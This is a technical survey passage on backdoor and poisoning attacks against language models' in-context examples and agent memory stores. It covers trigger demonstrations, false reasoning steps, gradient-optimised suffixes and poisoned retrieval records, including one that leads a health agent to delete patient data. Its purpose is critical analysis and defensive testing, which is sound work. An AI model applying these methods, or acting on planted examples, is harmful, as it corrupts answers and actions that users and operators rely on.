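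As a control for the SST-2 result, the researchers added the trigger to the requests for three of the OPT models but left the examples unaltered. The models gave the target answer only 1% to 3% of the time, so the altered examples account for nearly all of the effect.

The results on OLID, a dataset of messages labelled offensive or not offensive, are less convincing. The attack reached 100% on all five OPT models, with "not offensive" as the target. The reported percentages fit a test set of 858 messages, 239 of them offensive. A model that always answered "not offensive" would score 72.14% on that set, the same as the smallest OPT model scored before the attack. That model may already have been giving the attacker's answer to nearly every message. The paper reports no trigger-only control for this dataset.

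The attack worked much better when the trigger sentence came at the end of the demonstrations and the request. Success on SST-2 then ranged from 85% to almost 100% across the five models, compared with 9% to 36% when the sentence came at the start or in a random place. A trigger at the end is right next to the label, which probably makes it easier for the model to associate the two. A rare word at the end worked less reliably than a sentence, with success rates from 23% to 85%.

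ICLAttack also has a version in which the prompt format is the trigger. The attacker changes the words that join a text to its label, both in some of the negative demonstrations and around the user's request, but leaves the user's own text unchanged. On SST-2, this version succeeded 96.0% of the time on average, with benign accuracy at 90.7%. But the format is the template π from the prompt formula, which the application normally controls, so someone who can write only to the example store could not change it around the request.

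In one experiment where GPT-4 wrote summaries, the reported attack success rate was 92.7%. The researchers changed the reference answers in the demonstrations and also gave the model biased instructions, so this result doesn't extend the finding about correct labels.

### An extra step of reasoning

On harder tasks, demonstrations often include worked reasoning before the answer, a method called chain-of-thought prompting. Simply pairing a trigger with a wrong answer fails there. When Xiang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *BadChain*, tried it on six reasoning tasks, it succeeded at most 18.3% of the time. Their own attack inserts a false step that connects the correct reasoning to the wrong answer:

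clean demonstration: (q, r₁, …, r_M, a)

poisoned demonstration: (q + t, r₁, …, r_M, r\*, a\*)

Here q is the question, r₁ to r_M are the sound reasoning steps and a is the correct answer. The attacker adds the trigger t, the false step r\* and the answer a\* that follows from it. In the arithmetic tasks, the false step multiplies the result by 2.1. In a multiple-choice task, it changes the answer to the next letter, and in yes-or-no tasks, it reverses the answer.

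A BadChain attacker needs to edit several demonstrations and put the trigger in the request, but doesn't need the model's weights. Xiang and colleagues envision the attacker as a dishonest prompt-writing service or someone who intercepts prompts on their way to the model. Unlike ICLAttack, BadChain leaves wrong answers in the examples, so an audit that recalculated the answers would catch it.

The study's main success rate is the share of responses in which the model carries out the false step. A stricter rate counts only responses that end in exactly the answer the attacker wanted, which also requires the rest of the calculation to be right. The first column of figures below averages the main rate over six tasks, two kinds of trigger and two ways of sampling answers. The other columns cover GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a nonsense string as the trigger and one answer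 per question.

| Model | Average success (%) | GSM8K: false step (%) | GSM8K: exact target (%) | GSM8K: benign accuracy, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 89.0 | 91.2 → 90.9 |
| PaLM 2 | 87.1 | 89.1 | 48.9 | 59.3 → 58.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.1 | 79.2 | 60.1 | 72.2 → 69.0 |
| Llama-2-70B | 76.6 | 65.7 | 32.8 | 49.6 → 45.8 |

If the false step did not affect the rest of the reasoning, the exact-target rate would be roughly the main rate times the model's ordinary accuracy. For GPT-4 on GSM8K, that gives 0.970 × 0.912 = 88%, close to the 89% observed. For Llama-2 on harder competition problems, it gives 0.824 × 0.336 = 28%, but the observed rate was 5%. The attack could therefore usually force the chosen answer from GPT-4 on GSM8K, but on the harder problems it mostly disrupted Llama-2's reasoning without producing that answer.

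The stricter rate has its own flaw on yes-or-no questions, because any ordinary mistake matches the target answer. On these questions, the failed attacks without a false step scored 0% on the main rate, but 21% to 42% of the answers matched the target.

Benign accuracy sometimes drops more than it does in the table. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 59.6% to 42.6% on the competition problems, and a trigger made of rare words instead of a nonsense string lowered Llama-2's accuracy on GSM8K from 49.6% to 30.5%. An operator who monitored ordinary requests would probably notice losses of that size.

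The attacker must also control a large part of the prompt. Xiang and colleagues chose the number of poisoned demonstrations separately for each model and task, from three of seven to all eight. Attacking GPT-4 on GSM8K took four of eight. When every demonstration carried the trigger, GPT-3.5 still answered most GSM8K questions without the trigger correctly, so it had learned to associate the false step with the trigger. The trigger's position mattered here too. On GSM8K, moving it from the end of the request to the middle reduced the attack's success rate against GPT-4 from 97% to 6%, though the move made no difference on yes-or-no questions.

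Sampling ten answers and taking the majority is a common way to make answers more reliable, but it didn't help here. The attack's success rate was at least as high with majority voting as without it in 41 of 48 combinations of model, task and trigger. Voting removes random errors, but the false step appears consistently in the reasoning.

### Suffixes that affect every request

Zhou, Qiang and colleagues (2023), in *Hijacking Large Language Models via Adversarial In-Context Learning*, remove the need for a trigger. Their attack adds a few odd words to each demonstration and leaves the labels and the user's request alone. The aim is for the model to give the same answer whatever the user asks. In the notation used earlier, the attacker looks for suffixes δ₁ to δ_k that make this loss as small as possible:

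L = −log p(y_target | I ⊕ π(x₁ + δ₁, y₁) ⊕ … ⊕ π(xₖ + δₖ, yₖ) ⊕ π(x_test, ∗); θ)

The loss is small when the target answer is probable. Trying every combination of words would take far too long, so the search uses the model's gradients to estimate how changing a word would change the loss. For each suffix, the program lists the replacements with the largest estimated reductions in loss. It then draws a random batch of candidates from all the lists, calculates the actual loss for each, keeps the best and repeats.

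The search requires access to the model's internals. The attacker in the paper is a model publisher who also supplies the demonstrations. An outsider could presumably run the search on any model with public weights, but not on one available only through an interface that hides its gradients.

The researchers set "positive" as the target and trained the suffixes on two reviews. They then tested the suffixes on 1,000 other reviews, using randomly drawn demonstrations. The table shows accuracy on negative SST-2 reviews before and after the attack. Accuracy near zero means the model labelled almost every negative review positive.

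| Model | 2 demonstrations (%) | 4 demonstrations (%) | 8 demonstrations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 87.8 → 0.0 | 93.8 → 2.0 | 93.0 → 0.2 |
| Vicuna-7B | 81.2 → 42.2 | 81.4 → 19.0 | 82.6 → 0.8 |
| LLaMA-13B | 76.4 → 37.8 | 88.0 → 13.4 | 90.0 → 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.0 → 73.4 | 91.6 → 8.2 | 81.0 → 0.0 |

More demonstrations help the attacker because each one carries another suffix. Using gradients to choose the suffixes mattered most for the newest model, Llama-3.1-8B. A word search without gradients reduced LLaMA-13B's accuracy to 0% with eight demonstrations but left Llama-3.1-8B's at 84.8%. Typos in the style of advICL, the wording attack described earlier, left Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at 85.8%.

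The suffixes also worked when the researchers attached them to different demonstrations or moved them from one film-review dataset to another. This attack is therefore more relevant to an example store than advICL, whose edits often lost their effect on a new request. But the tests didn't use a retriever, and odd words at the end of an example could make it less similar to future requests.

The attacker had less control when the model had four news topics to choose from. LLaMA-7B with eight demonstrations labelled every technology story correctly, as the attacker intended, but it also labelled 56% of sports stories correctly.

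Every request is under attack, so there is no benign accuracy to preserve. On a balanced set of reviews, a system that always answers "positive" scores 50%, and simply counting its answers would reveal the attack. The attack suits someone who needs wrong answers only briefly, or whose altered examples are retrieved for only a narrow group of requests.

Zhou and colleagues also used suffixes for jailbreaking, or getting a model to answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct failed to refuse 2.2% of harmful requests with no demonstrations, 28.6% with two altered demonstrations and 62.0% with four. Harmful demonstrations without suffixes had almost no effect. They counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success, so the successes probably include some useless replies. The demonstrations were harmful questions with compliant answers, so a content filter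 on the store would have a good chance of catching them.

### Edits made without knowing the model

*Data Poisoning for In-context Learning* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) assumes a much weaker attacker, who can edit part of the dataset that supplies the demonstrations but doesn't know the model, the number of demonstrations in the prompt, the prompt template or the users' questions.

Without a known model or request, the attacker can't work towards a particular answer. The attack, called ICLPoison, instead tries to distort the internal representation that a model forms of the task. It runs each example through an openly available model, together with a stand-in request, and records the vector h_l that each layer l produces at the last word fragment of the prompt. Earlier research had linked these vectors to how well a model learns from examples. The attacker then looks for the edit δ that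 maximises

min over l of ‖ h_l(x) / ‖h_l(x)‖ − h_l(δ(x)) / ‖h_l(δ(x))‖ ‖

Dividing each vector by its length leaves only its direction, so the squared distance between two vectors equals 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. The formula takes the minimum over layers because the edit should disturb all of them. In a preliminary experiment with LLaMA-2-7B, adding random noise to every layer lowered accuracy more than adding it to only the most useful layer.

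The edits replace words with synonyms, change single characters or add a short suffix. A greedy search finds them, and the labels stay the same. They lowered GPT-4's accuracy by a modest 10%, without access to the model's internals. The method doesn't control which wrong answers appear, so it is more like the previous section's accuracy tests than ICLAttack or BadChain. However, its assumptions better fit an outsider who can write to a store.

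### When the supplier of examples is the attacker

Companies may buy or download tools that select demonstrations for them. Ge, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstration Attack against In-Context Learning for Code Intelligence*, study a supplier who misuses that position. The tool normally returns good examples. When it detects certain variable or method names, it alters them before they reach the model. The trigger is thus a switch in the supplier's software, and the model never has to learn it. (The paper is not consistent about whether the software looks for these names in the user's code or in the retrieved examples.)

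A customer who tries such a tool will see a benefit. On a task of finding defects in C code, CodeLlama-7B scored 49.8% without examples and 64.3% with five good ones.

The DICE attack first uses ordinary embedding retrieval to find the stored code most similar to the user's. It then renames local variables in those examples, which doesn't change how the code behaves. To decide which variable to rename first, DICE removes each one in turn and measures how much the model's output changes. The model generates 80 replacement names, and DICE keeps the 40 closest in meaning to the original and tries them until the model's answer changes.

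The altered code therefore still resembles the user's code, and its label is still correct. Six people with coding experience rated it more natural, more similar to the request and more relevant to its label than code altered by two earlier methods.

With five altered examples, the accuracy of StarChat, a 16-billion-parameter code model, fell from 60.3% to 14.6% on defect detection. On a task of deciding whether two pieces of Java code do the same thing, its accuracy fell from 83.9% to 19.1%. CodeLlama's accuracy on def​ect detection fell from 64.3% to 25.8% with five altered examples and from 58.4% to 44.7% with one. The search needed about 4 model calls per flipped answer with one example and about 252 with five.

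The reported attack success rates are hard to interpret. For StarChat on the Java task, accuracy fell by 64.9 percentage points, so at least 64.9% of the answers must have changed from right to wrong, but the paper gives a success rate of 40.8%. The accuracy figures are safer to use, but they count both sound code newly judged defective and defective code newly judged sound, and a real attacker might only want the second.

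For models that were too expensive to query repeatedly, Ge and colleagues tuned the altered examples on CodeLlama against a random set of requests and then reused them. The quality of code summaries from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell by 2.6% to 13.0% in seven of eight settings, and by 24.2% in the eighth, GPT-4 with three Java examples. An attacker who can't tune the examples to the model and the request loses most of the effect shown in the main results.

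### How the attacks compare

| Attack | What the attacker must control | Do labels stay correct? | Must the request contain a trigger? | Source of demonstrations in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLAttack, sentence trigger | several demonstrations and some text in the request | yes | yes | fixed set |
| ICLAttack, format trigger | the template around demonstrations and request | yes | no, the template is the trigger | fixed set |
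| BadChain | several demonstrations and some text in the request | no | yes | fixed set |
| Gradient-guided suffixes | all demonstrations, plus the model's gradients | yes | no | random draws |
| ICLPoison | part of the dataset, plus any open model | yes | no | random draws |
| DICE | the tool that supplies examples, plus repeated access to a model | yes | not for the model, though the tool may look for keywords | retrieved, then altered |

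DICE is the only one of these attacks that was tested with a retriever, but the examples were altered after retrieval, so the altered text did not have to be selected by the retriever to reach the prompt. AgentPoison, the trigger attack on agents' records mentioned earlier, does include that selection step.

Tests with fixed demonstrations make the attack look easier than it would be against a system that retrieves its examples. ICLAttack used at least four altered examples in one prompt, and BadChain usually needed to alter about half of the examples or more. With a retriever, the attacker would have to place several records close to the same request. A trigger that appears in both the request and the stored examples might help, particularly under BM25, which gives more weight to rare shared words.

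### Larger and newer models

Xiang and colleagues conclude that models with stronger reasoning are more susceptible to BadChain. Of the four models they tested, GPT-4 was both the most accurate and the easiest to attack. The pattern isn't perfect, because PaLM 2 was less accurate than GPT-3.5 on average but slightly easier to attack. Still, the overall pattern agrees with the earlier finding that larger models follow reversed labels more readily.

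Zhou and colleagues report the opposite for suffixes, but the protection they found was limited. With two demonstrations, accuracy on negative SST-2 reviews fell to 0.4% for LLaMA-7B and 37.8% for LLaMA-13B. With eight, both fell to zero.

Model size had no consistent effect on ICLAttack's success. Its sentence trigger succeeded 96% of the time on Falcon-7B and 87% on Falcon-180B, but 98% on OPT-66B, the largest OPT model tested. A plausible explanation is that a capable model learns a clear rule from examples, even a malicious one, but is harder to mislead with meaningless strings.

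None of these studies tests a model released after 2024. Current models often reason at length before they answer, and they might copy a false step or reject it. GPT-4 did both. In one case, when also asked to explain the trigger, it calculated the attacker's result of 126% but left it out after concluding that it made no sense for the question. *Critical-CoT* (2026), which proposes a defence, still treats BadChain-style examples as a threat. *AKRASIA* (2026), a study of code models that reason, says that backdoor attacks of this kind, which take effect only when the model is in use, are underexplored.

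### Running the test

An operator can test for a backdoor with four runs over the same requests, excluding those whose correct answer is the target answer. The trigger can be any harmless phrase that real requests don't contain. The figures are invented and assume 200 support tickets that should not go to billing.

| Demonstrations | Trigger in the request? | Tickets sent to billing |
|---|---|---|
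| unaltered | no | 6 (3%) |
| unaltered | yes | 10 (5%) |
| altered | no | 12 (6%) |
| altered | yes | 150 (75%) |

The raw success rate is 75%, but the trigger alone produces 5%, so the altered examples add 70 percentage points. The two runs without a trigger differ by 3 points, which is the side effect on ordinary requests. The control runs would have settled the doubt about the OLID results. For attacks that need no trigger, the two runs without one are enough.

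The operator should run the test with the application's real template, since fixed text between the request and the answer could separate the trigger from the label. The operator should also try the trigger at the end of the request, where it worked best in the published experiments. If the system produces reasoning or a sequence of actions, the operator should record whether the false step appears and whether the final result is the one the attacker intended. A model may follow the attacker's step and still get the rest wrong, as Llama-2 did.

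Repeating the test with one, two and four altered demonstrations is also worthwhile, because the smallest number that forces the chosen answer is how many poisoned examples a retriever would have to return together.

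## Testing whether a planted example will be retrieved

To get m planted examples into the k retrieved for a prompt, an attacker must make each one more similar to the request than the existing example ranked k − m + 1. Suppose k is 4 and the best existing matches have similarities of 0.81, 0.74, 0.70 and 0.58. A single planted example needs a similarity above 0.58, while four, enough to fill the prompt, each need more than 0.81. Lower-ranked entries make no difference, so a larger store is harder to attack only if it contains closer matches.

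An attacker who knows the exact request can easily get a planted example retrieved. Example stores usually encode new and stored requests with the same encoder, so a planted example with identical wording has a cosine similarity of 1, the maximum. Most attackers have to guess the request, so their success depends on how many different requests will retrieve one of a few planted examples.

### Why a few examples can win many requests

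Let h₁ to hₙ be the vectors of the requests that the attacker wants to affect, and p the vector of the planted example, all of length 1. The average similarity between the planted example and the requests is

(1/n) · (h₁ · p + … + hₙ · p) = h̄ · p, where h̄ = (h₁ + … + hₙ) / n

The attacker can therefore aim the planted example at the average request embedding, h̄. For example, if three request embeddings point at −30°, 0° and 30° in a plane, a planted example at 0° has cosine similarities of 0.87, 1 and 0.87 with them. If they point at 0°, 120° and 240°, their average is zero and no single example can be close to all three.

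*GASLITEing the Retrieval* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2024) presents an attack called GASLITE that is based on this formula. GASLITE adds about 100 word fragments to the message an attacker wants to spread, using the encoder's gradients to choose fragments that bring the whole text close to h̄. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested it on nine retrievers and a collection of 8.8 million web passages.

| What the attacker knows | Planted passages | Requests with a planted passage in the top ten |
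|---|---|---|
| the exact request | 1 | 100% for every retriever |
| the topic, with sample requests | 10 | 27% to 100%, above half for six of nine retrievers |
| only a broad sample of all requests | 100 | 0.5% to 94%, below 19% for seven of nine retrievers |

The middle row is probably the best guide to a typical example store, because requests to one company's support desk cover a narrow range of subjects. In one test of this kind, Ben-Tov and Sharif promoted an invented phone. Ten plain copies of its advertisement never reached the top ten results, but ten optimised versions got it there for 76% of new requests about buying a phone, even though the collection had about 115,000 passages mentioning the iPhone or its maker.

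The large differences between retrievers have at least two likely causes. Some retrievers score by dot product, so an attacker can raise a planted example's score by lengthening its vector. Others have crowded embedding spaces, where most vectors lie in a narrow cone, so even random pairs of texts have high similarity and one vector can be close to many others. If the vectors were spread evenly over 768 dimensions, two random texts would typically have a similarity within about 1/√768 ≈ 0.04 of zero. E5, which has a crowded space, returned a planted passage for 70% of requests on the chosen topics, compared with 38% for MiniLM, whose vectors are more evenly spread.

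Later work supports the link between crowding and successful poisoning but doesn't establish that crowding is the cause. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) reports a correlation of r = 0.91 between the two across a handful of retrievers, on one collection of web passages. When the researchers retrained a small retriever to spread its vectors out, it handled reworded requests no better, and they did not report whether it resisted planted documents.

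### AgentPoison moves the request as well

GASLITE changes only the stored text. AgentPoison, by Chen and colleagues, also lets the attacker put a trigger in the victim's request. The planted records contain the same trigger, so the attacker can move the request and the records to the same empty part of the embedding space.

The attacker has the encoder's weights but cannot change the language model. Having the weights is realistic for the many systems that use public encoders, and the attacker may not need them. *TROPT* (2026), a toolkit for this kind of text search, includes an attack on proprietary encoders that requires only ordinary API access.

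Chen and colleagues search for a trigger t that solves

minimise L_uni + λ · L_cpt, subject to L_tar ≤ η_tar and L_coh ≤ η_coh

The uniqueness loss, L_uni, pushes requests with the trigger away from ordinary ones:

L_uni = −(1 / (N · |Q|)) · Σₙ Σⱼ ‖E(qⱼ ⊕ t) − cₙ‖

Here E is the encoder, Q is a sample of ordinary requests qⱼ, and c₁ to c_N are the centres of the clusters of ordinary requests. The sum measures the average distance from triggered requests to those centres, and the minus sign makes the loss fall as that distance grows.

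The compactness loss, L_cpt, pulls the triggered requests towards each other:

L_cpt = (1 / |Q|) · Σⱼ ‖E(qⱼ ⊕ t) − Ē(t)‖

Ē(t) is the average vector of the triggered requests. The weight λ sets how much compactness counts relative to uniqueness.

The other two parts are limits. L_tar is minus the average probability that the model produces the attacker's target action when the planted records are in its prompt. L_coh measures how unlikely the triggered request looks to GPT-2, a small language model, so keeping it low keeps the text readable. (The paper sets η_tar to 0.8. L_tar as printed is never positive and would always meet that limit, so the intended condition is presumably a probability of at least 80%.)

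The following example shows what the first two parts do. Ordinary requests form two clusters in a plane, centred on (0, 0) and (6, 0). The attacker tries two triggers on one request from each cluster, with λ = 1.

| | Trigger A | Trigger B |
|---|---|---|
| First request with the trigger | (0, 4) | (2, 8) |
| Second request with the trigger | (6, 4) | (4, 8) |
| Average distance to the two centres | 5.6 | 8.6 |
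| Average distance to their own midpoint | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| L_uni + L_cpt | −2.6 | −7.6 |

Now the attacker plants a record made from the first request, and a victim sends the second request with the trigger. Under trigger A, the planted record is 6 units from the victim's request, but an ordinary record at (6, 0) is only 4 away and ranks higher. Under trigger B, the planted record is 2 units away and the ordinary one 8.2, so the planted record wins. If the victim leaves out the trigger and the request lands at (6, 1), the ordinary record is 1 unit away and the planted one 8.1. The planted record then stays out of the prompt, which is why this kind of attack can leave benign accuracy almost unchanged. (Retrievers generally compare directions instead of distances, but the two give the same ranking when all vectors have the same length.)

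The search starts from a phrase that a language model wrote to suit the agent's task. At each step, the program picks one word fragment in the phrase and uses gradients to shortlist 500 replacements. It samples 100 of them, favouring readable ones, discards any that make the target action less likely, and keeps those with the lowest combined loss.

### The three agents

Chen and colleagues attacked a driving agent, a question-answering agent and an agent that manages health records.

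| Agent | Store | Planted records | Share of the store | Trigger length | Attacker's aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Driver | 23,000 driving experiences | 20 | 0.09% | 6 tokens | a sudden stop |
| ReAct | 10,000 Wikipedia passages | 4 | 0.04% | 5 tokens | a wrong or unhelpful answer |
| EHRAgent | 700 past tasks | 2 | 0.29% | 2 tokens | deletion of a patient's data |

The paper gives a poisoning rate below 0.1%, which holds for the first two agents, but the rate for the health agent, EHRAgent, is almost three times as high. EHRAgent normally starts with only four stored experiences. The researchers added the 700 because almost every attack they tried worked on a memory that small. An agent with a new, nearly empty memory may therefore be easier to attack than the published figures suggest.

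The driving agent's planted records were real experiences in which stopping was the correct action, with the trigger added. A reviewer would find no wrong action in them, as with the correctly labelled examples in ICLAttack. The other two agents' records contained altered outputs.

The comparison covered four other ways of choosing a trigger. GCG and AutoDAN come from research on jailbreaking, CPA is an earlier attack on retrievers, and BadChain is the reasoning attack described above. The table averages results over the 12 combinations of three agents, two language models (GPT-3.5 and a version of LLaMA 3) and two retrievers.

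| Attack | Retrieval success (%) | End-to-end success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20 | 39 |
| BadChain | 27 | 42 |
| AutoDAN | 48 | 44 |
| CPA | 58 | 49 |
| AgentPoison | 81 | 63 |

AgentPoison leads GCG by 61 percentage points on retrieval, but by only 23 on the final harmful outcome.

Benign accuracy hardly changed. The paper reports an average loss of 0.74 points, which matches its results table if every gain counts as zero. With the gains included, the average change is close to zero. The largest loss was 4 points, for the question-answering agent with LLaMA 3.

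### What the 81% and the 63% measure

The paper's results section gives an average retrieval success rate of 81.2%, which the abstract describes as an attack success rate above 80%. The end-to-end success rate, which counts attacks that affect the agent's final action, averaged 62.6%.

Chen and colleagues count a retrieval as successful only when every retrieved record is planted. They chose this rule because some agents filter what they retrieve. Agent-Driver, for instance, uses a language model to pick the most relevant of the retrieved experiences, and the model might pick a clean record even if only one were retrieved.

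The strict rule makes the result depend on k. Two planted records can fill the prompt only if the agent retrieves no more than two, and if it retrieves eight, the attacker needs to plant at least eight. The paper also reports 62% retrieval success with a single planted record, which is possible under this rule only if the agent retrieves just one record. One or two planted records may not have the same effect on a system with a larger k.

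The end-to-end rate is harder to interpret. If an attack worked only by filling the prompt with planted records that led to the target action, the end-to-end rate could not exceed the retrieval rate times the rate of target actions after successful retrieval. The table compares the end-to-end rate with this product for one of the two retrievers.

| Agent and model | Retrieved (%) | Target action, if retrieved (%) | Product (%) | End-to-end (%) |
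|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, GPT-3.5 | 80.0 | 68.5 | 54.8 | 56.8 |
| Driving, LLaMA 3 | 78.0 | 94.7 | 73.9 | 54.7 |
| Questions, GPT-3.5 | 65.5 | 73.6 | 48.2 | 58.6 |
| Questions, LLaMA 3 | 58.4 | 22.5 | 13.1 | 72.3 |
| Health, GPT-3.5 | 98.9 | 97.9 | 96.8 | 58.3 |
| Health, LLaMA 3 | 100.0 | 21.5 | 21.5 | 65.6 |

The problem is clearest for the question-answering agent with LLaMA 3, where the product is 13% but the end-to-end rate is 72%. Any wrong or unhelpful answer from this agent counts as end-to-end success, and LLaMA 3 already got 52.5% of the questions wrong before the attack. Across the four question-answering settings, the end-to-end rate is only 20 to 30 percentage points above the agent's ordinary error rate. That difference is a better estimate of the harm, but it is still rough because the trigger alone might cause some errors.

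For the driving agent, an attack counts as successful end to end if the planned path departs too far from the correct one over the next three seconds, which can also happen without an attack. With GPT-3.5 and the retriever in the table, GCG filled the prompt with planted records in 18.5% of cases but succeeded end to end in 37.8%. Some of these successes may come from prompts that mixed planted and clean records, and others from ordinary driving errors or the trigger itself. The control recommended in the previous section, with the trigger in the request but no planted records, would help separate these causes.

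The health agent's end-to-end rate looks more meaningful because accidental deletions should be rare. But the target action is a particular statement in the agent's reasoning, and LLaMA 3 often issued the deletion command without it. A monitor that checked only for the statement would have missed most of those deletions. The sample is also small. The paper reports using 100 health requests, which should make the overall rates whole percentages, but the LLaMA 3 figures fit 61 requests much better. A rate of 65.6% on 61 requests has a margin of error of about 12 points.

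### Which parts of the method matter

Chen and colleagues removed each part of the objective in turn, using GPT-3.5 and one retriever. These are the retrieval rates.

| Version | Driving (%) | Questions (%) | Health (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 80.0 | 65.5 | 98.9 |
| Without uniqueness | 57.4 | 25.5 | 65.6 |
| Without compactness | 63.0 | 38.6 | 82.0 |
| Without the target limit | 81.3 | 57.1 | 90.2 |
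| Without the readability limit | 83.5 | 67.7 | 95.4 |

Uniqueness matters most, followed by compactness. Removing uniqueness also reduced benign accuracy more than removing compactness did on all three agents, although the paper's text says benign accuracy depends more on compactness. The target limit has little clear value, since removing it raised the health agent's end-to-end rate from 58.3% to 83.6% but lowered the question-answering agent's from 58.6% to 45.9%.

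According to one of the paper's headings, the attack works with one planted record and a one-token trigger. But one experiment used a single planted record with a four-token trigger, and the other used a one-token trigger with 32 planted records. Neither shows whether the attack works with a single record and a one-token trigger together.

Small changes to the trigger can stop the request from matching the planted example. Adding three random letters lowered retrieval on the driving agent from 80.0% to 46.9%, while adding a word lowered it only to 78.4%. For the question-answering agent, the same changes apparently raised retrieval from 65.5% to between 84.9% and 92.9%. The paper doesn't explain this increase, and we wouldn't rely on those figures. It also reports that the attack still works against perplexity filtering and rephrasing, two defences discussed later.

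In *MemPoison*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested an adapted version of AgentPoison with one planted record among 2,000 ordinary ones. In a plain store, the planted record ranked first for 83% of triggered requests to a personal assistant, 59% to a medical one and 43% to a financial one. The assistants followed it for 72%, 51% and 43% of triggered requests, respectively. When the memory was LangMem or Mem0, which extract and rewrite information before saving it, the record ranked first at most 3% of the time.

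Wang and colleagues used a trigger that resembles a name so that their own attack would survive that rewriting. The planted record still ranked first more than 95% of the time as the number of ordinary records grew from 1,000 to 7,000. Newer language models offered little protection once the record was in the prompt. With GPT-5.4, the planted record ranked first for 94% of triggered requests and the agent followed it for 85%. With Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 91% and 88%.

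In their experiments with five planted records, the weaker attacks succeeded most often when k, the number of records the agent retrieves, was about five. They succeeded less often at higher k, as clean records filled the extra places. Their own attack still worked every time, so a larger k weakens some attacks but isn't a reliable defence.

### Transfer between retrievers

An attacker who doesn't know which encoder a system uses can tune the attack on a public one and hope it transfers. Chen and colleagues found that triggers generally transferred well among five open retrievers and to OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, especially between retrievers trained similarly. Wang and colleagues tested eight encoders and also found good transfer between many pairs, but transfer to aMPNet, whose embeddings are evenly spread, was weaker.

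*On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* reports the opposite result. The study tuned 50 documents to one of eight retrievers, planted them in collections of millions of documents, and tested them on the other seven retrievers. For every pair of retrievers, a planted document reached the top 20 for less than 1% of requests.

The likely explanation is that those attackers controlled only the documents. There is no obvious reason for a string tuned to one encoder's peculiarities to work on another. In AgentPoison and MemPoison, the request and the planted record contain the same unusual words, and almost any encoder will rate texts that share words as somewhat more similar. The results for BadChain fit this explanation. Its triggers were not tuned for retrieval, yet planted records still filled the driving agent's prompt in 36% to 43% of cases. Keeping the encoder secret therefore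 gives an operator little protection if an attacker can influence the requests as well as the store.

When the attacker had the encoder, success varied widely from one encoder to another. On questions that require facts from several articles, 50 planted documents reached the top 20 for 99.5% of requests with Contriever, 55% with BGE-M3, 11% with the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 and 0% with GTE. Within the Qwen3 family, the rate fell from 25% for the smallest model to 11% for the largest. The attack in that study was an improved version of HotFlip, an older search method. GASLITE easily beat another HotFlip-based attack in Ben-Tov and Sharif's tests, so a stronger attack might do better than 0% against GTE.

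### When the trigger can reach the request

The AgentPoison attack works only if the victim's request contains the trigger, and AgentPoison tests it by adding the trigger to the request directly. This would be hard to do with the driving agent, because its requests consist largely of numbers about the traffic situation. An outsider would presumably have to tamper with the car's own software to insert a phrase. To attack the health agent, an attacker would need a staff member to type two tokens unrelated to the question.

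As with ICLAttack, the assumption is more realistic when the attacker writes the text that the system processes. Wang and colleagues also describe triggers hidden in web pages, shared documents or emails that a user asks an agent to summarise. This works only if the retriever encodes the hidden text, which might happen if the agent searches its memory again after each observation, but would not if it searches only once, using the user's original instruction.

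Attackers could also choose a phrase that victims already use, such as a product name. This leaves them less freedom to tune the phrase, and the retriever might return planted records for many harmless requests, which would make the attack easier to notice.

Some attacks need no trigger because the planted record resembles the requests the attacker wants to affect. In one part of *Hidden in Memory* (2026), agents retrieved planted memories for 94% to 98% of requests related to the attacker's goal and 13% to 18% of unrelated ones. *MemoryGraft* (2025) also relies on similarity to ordinary tasks. A test that uses only unusual trigger phrases would miss these attacks.

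### Keyword search, hybrid search and reranking

Hybrid retrieval combines an embedding score with a keyword score such as BM25. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, tested it on about 68,000 questions and answers about computer security, using this formula:

score = α · v + (1 − α) · b

Here v is the embedding similarity and b the BM25 score, both rescaled from 0 to 1 for each request. Each attack planted two documents, both of which had to appear in the top five. This happened in 19 of 50 attacks with embeddings alone, and in none with hybrid retrieval at any of the three values of α tested. The attack had optimised the documents' meaning but not their vocabulary, so they scored too low on keywords.

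Thornton then optimised both scores at once, and all 25 attacks got their two documents retrieved. Thornton reports an overall success rate of 20% to 44%, because success also requires that the documents rarely appear for harmless requests. The paper compares this range with the 38% retrieval rate for embeddings alone, but the original attack's overall success rate was only 6%. The later test also used a smaller collection of 2,000 documents. These results therefore don't show that hybrid retrieval reduces the risk from an attacker who prepares for it.

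The paper's advice to set α at 0.5 or less is also questionable, because the combined attack was most successful at 0.3 (44%) and least successful at 0.7 (20%). A lower α puts more weight on keywords, which helps an attacker who has chosen the right ones.

An attacker may need to know only a few words of a request to get planted text retrieved. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026), an attacker who knew two randomly chosen terms from each request got a hybrid retriever to return planted text for 39.5% of 162 long scientific queries. *RAGuard* (2026) reports almost no successful attacks on BM25, which ranks texts by keywords, even with 20% of the collection poisoned. Its planted texts were rewrites that kept most of the original keywords, so they had little ranking advantage over the originals.

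BM25 might even help trigger attacks. In the formula given earlier, a word found in only 2 of 700 records has a weight of log(698.5 / 2.5) = 5.6, while a word found in 70 has a weight of log(630.5 / 70.5) = 2.2. A rare trigger that appears in both the request and the planted records would count more than twice as much as a moderately common word. This is a prediction from the formula, because Chen and colleagues tested only embedding retrievers and Wang and colleagues list hybrid retrieval as an open question.

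Some systems also use a second model to reorder, or rerank, the first results before they enter the prompt. *ProGRank* (2026) proposes a reranking method that pushes planted passages down without retraining. But *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) describes an attack written to get past reranking, with passages that introduce the subject and read as complete explanations. A reranker makes it harder to get a meaningless string into the prompt, but may do little against a well-written example that actually resembles the request.

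### Measuring exposure in a real store

Before planting anything, an operator can run a test program on a few hundred past requests and record each request's similarity to the existing examples in its top k. One planted example would have to beat the k-th highest similarity to be retrieved, and k planted examples would all have to beat the highest to fill the prompt. A planted example could be retrieved most easily for requests with unusually low values, because the store has few examples similar to them.

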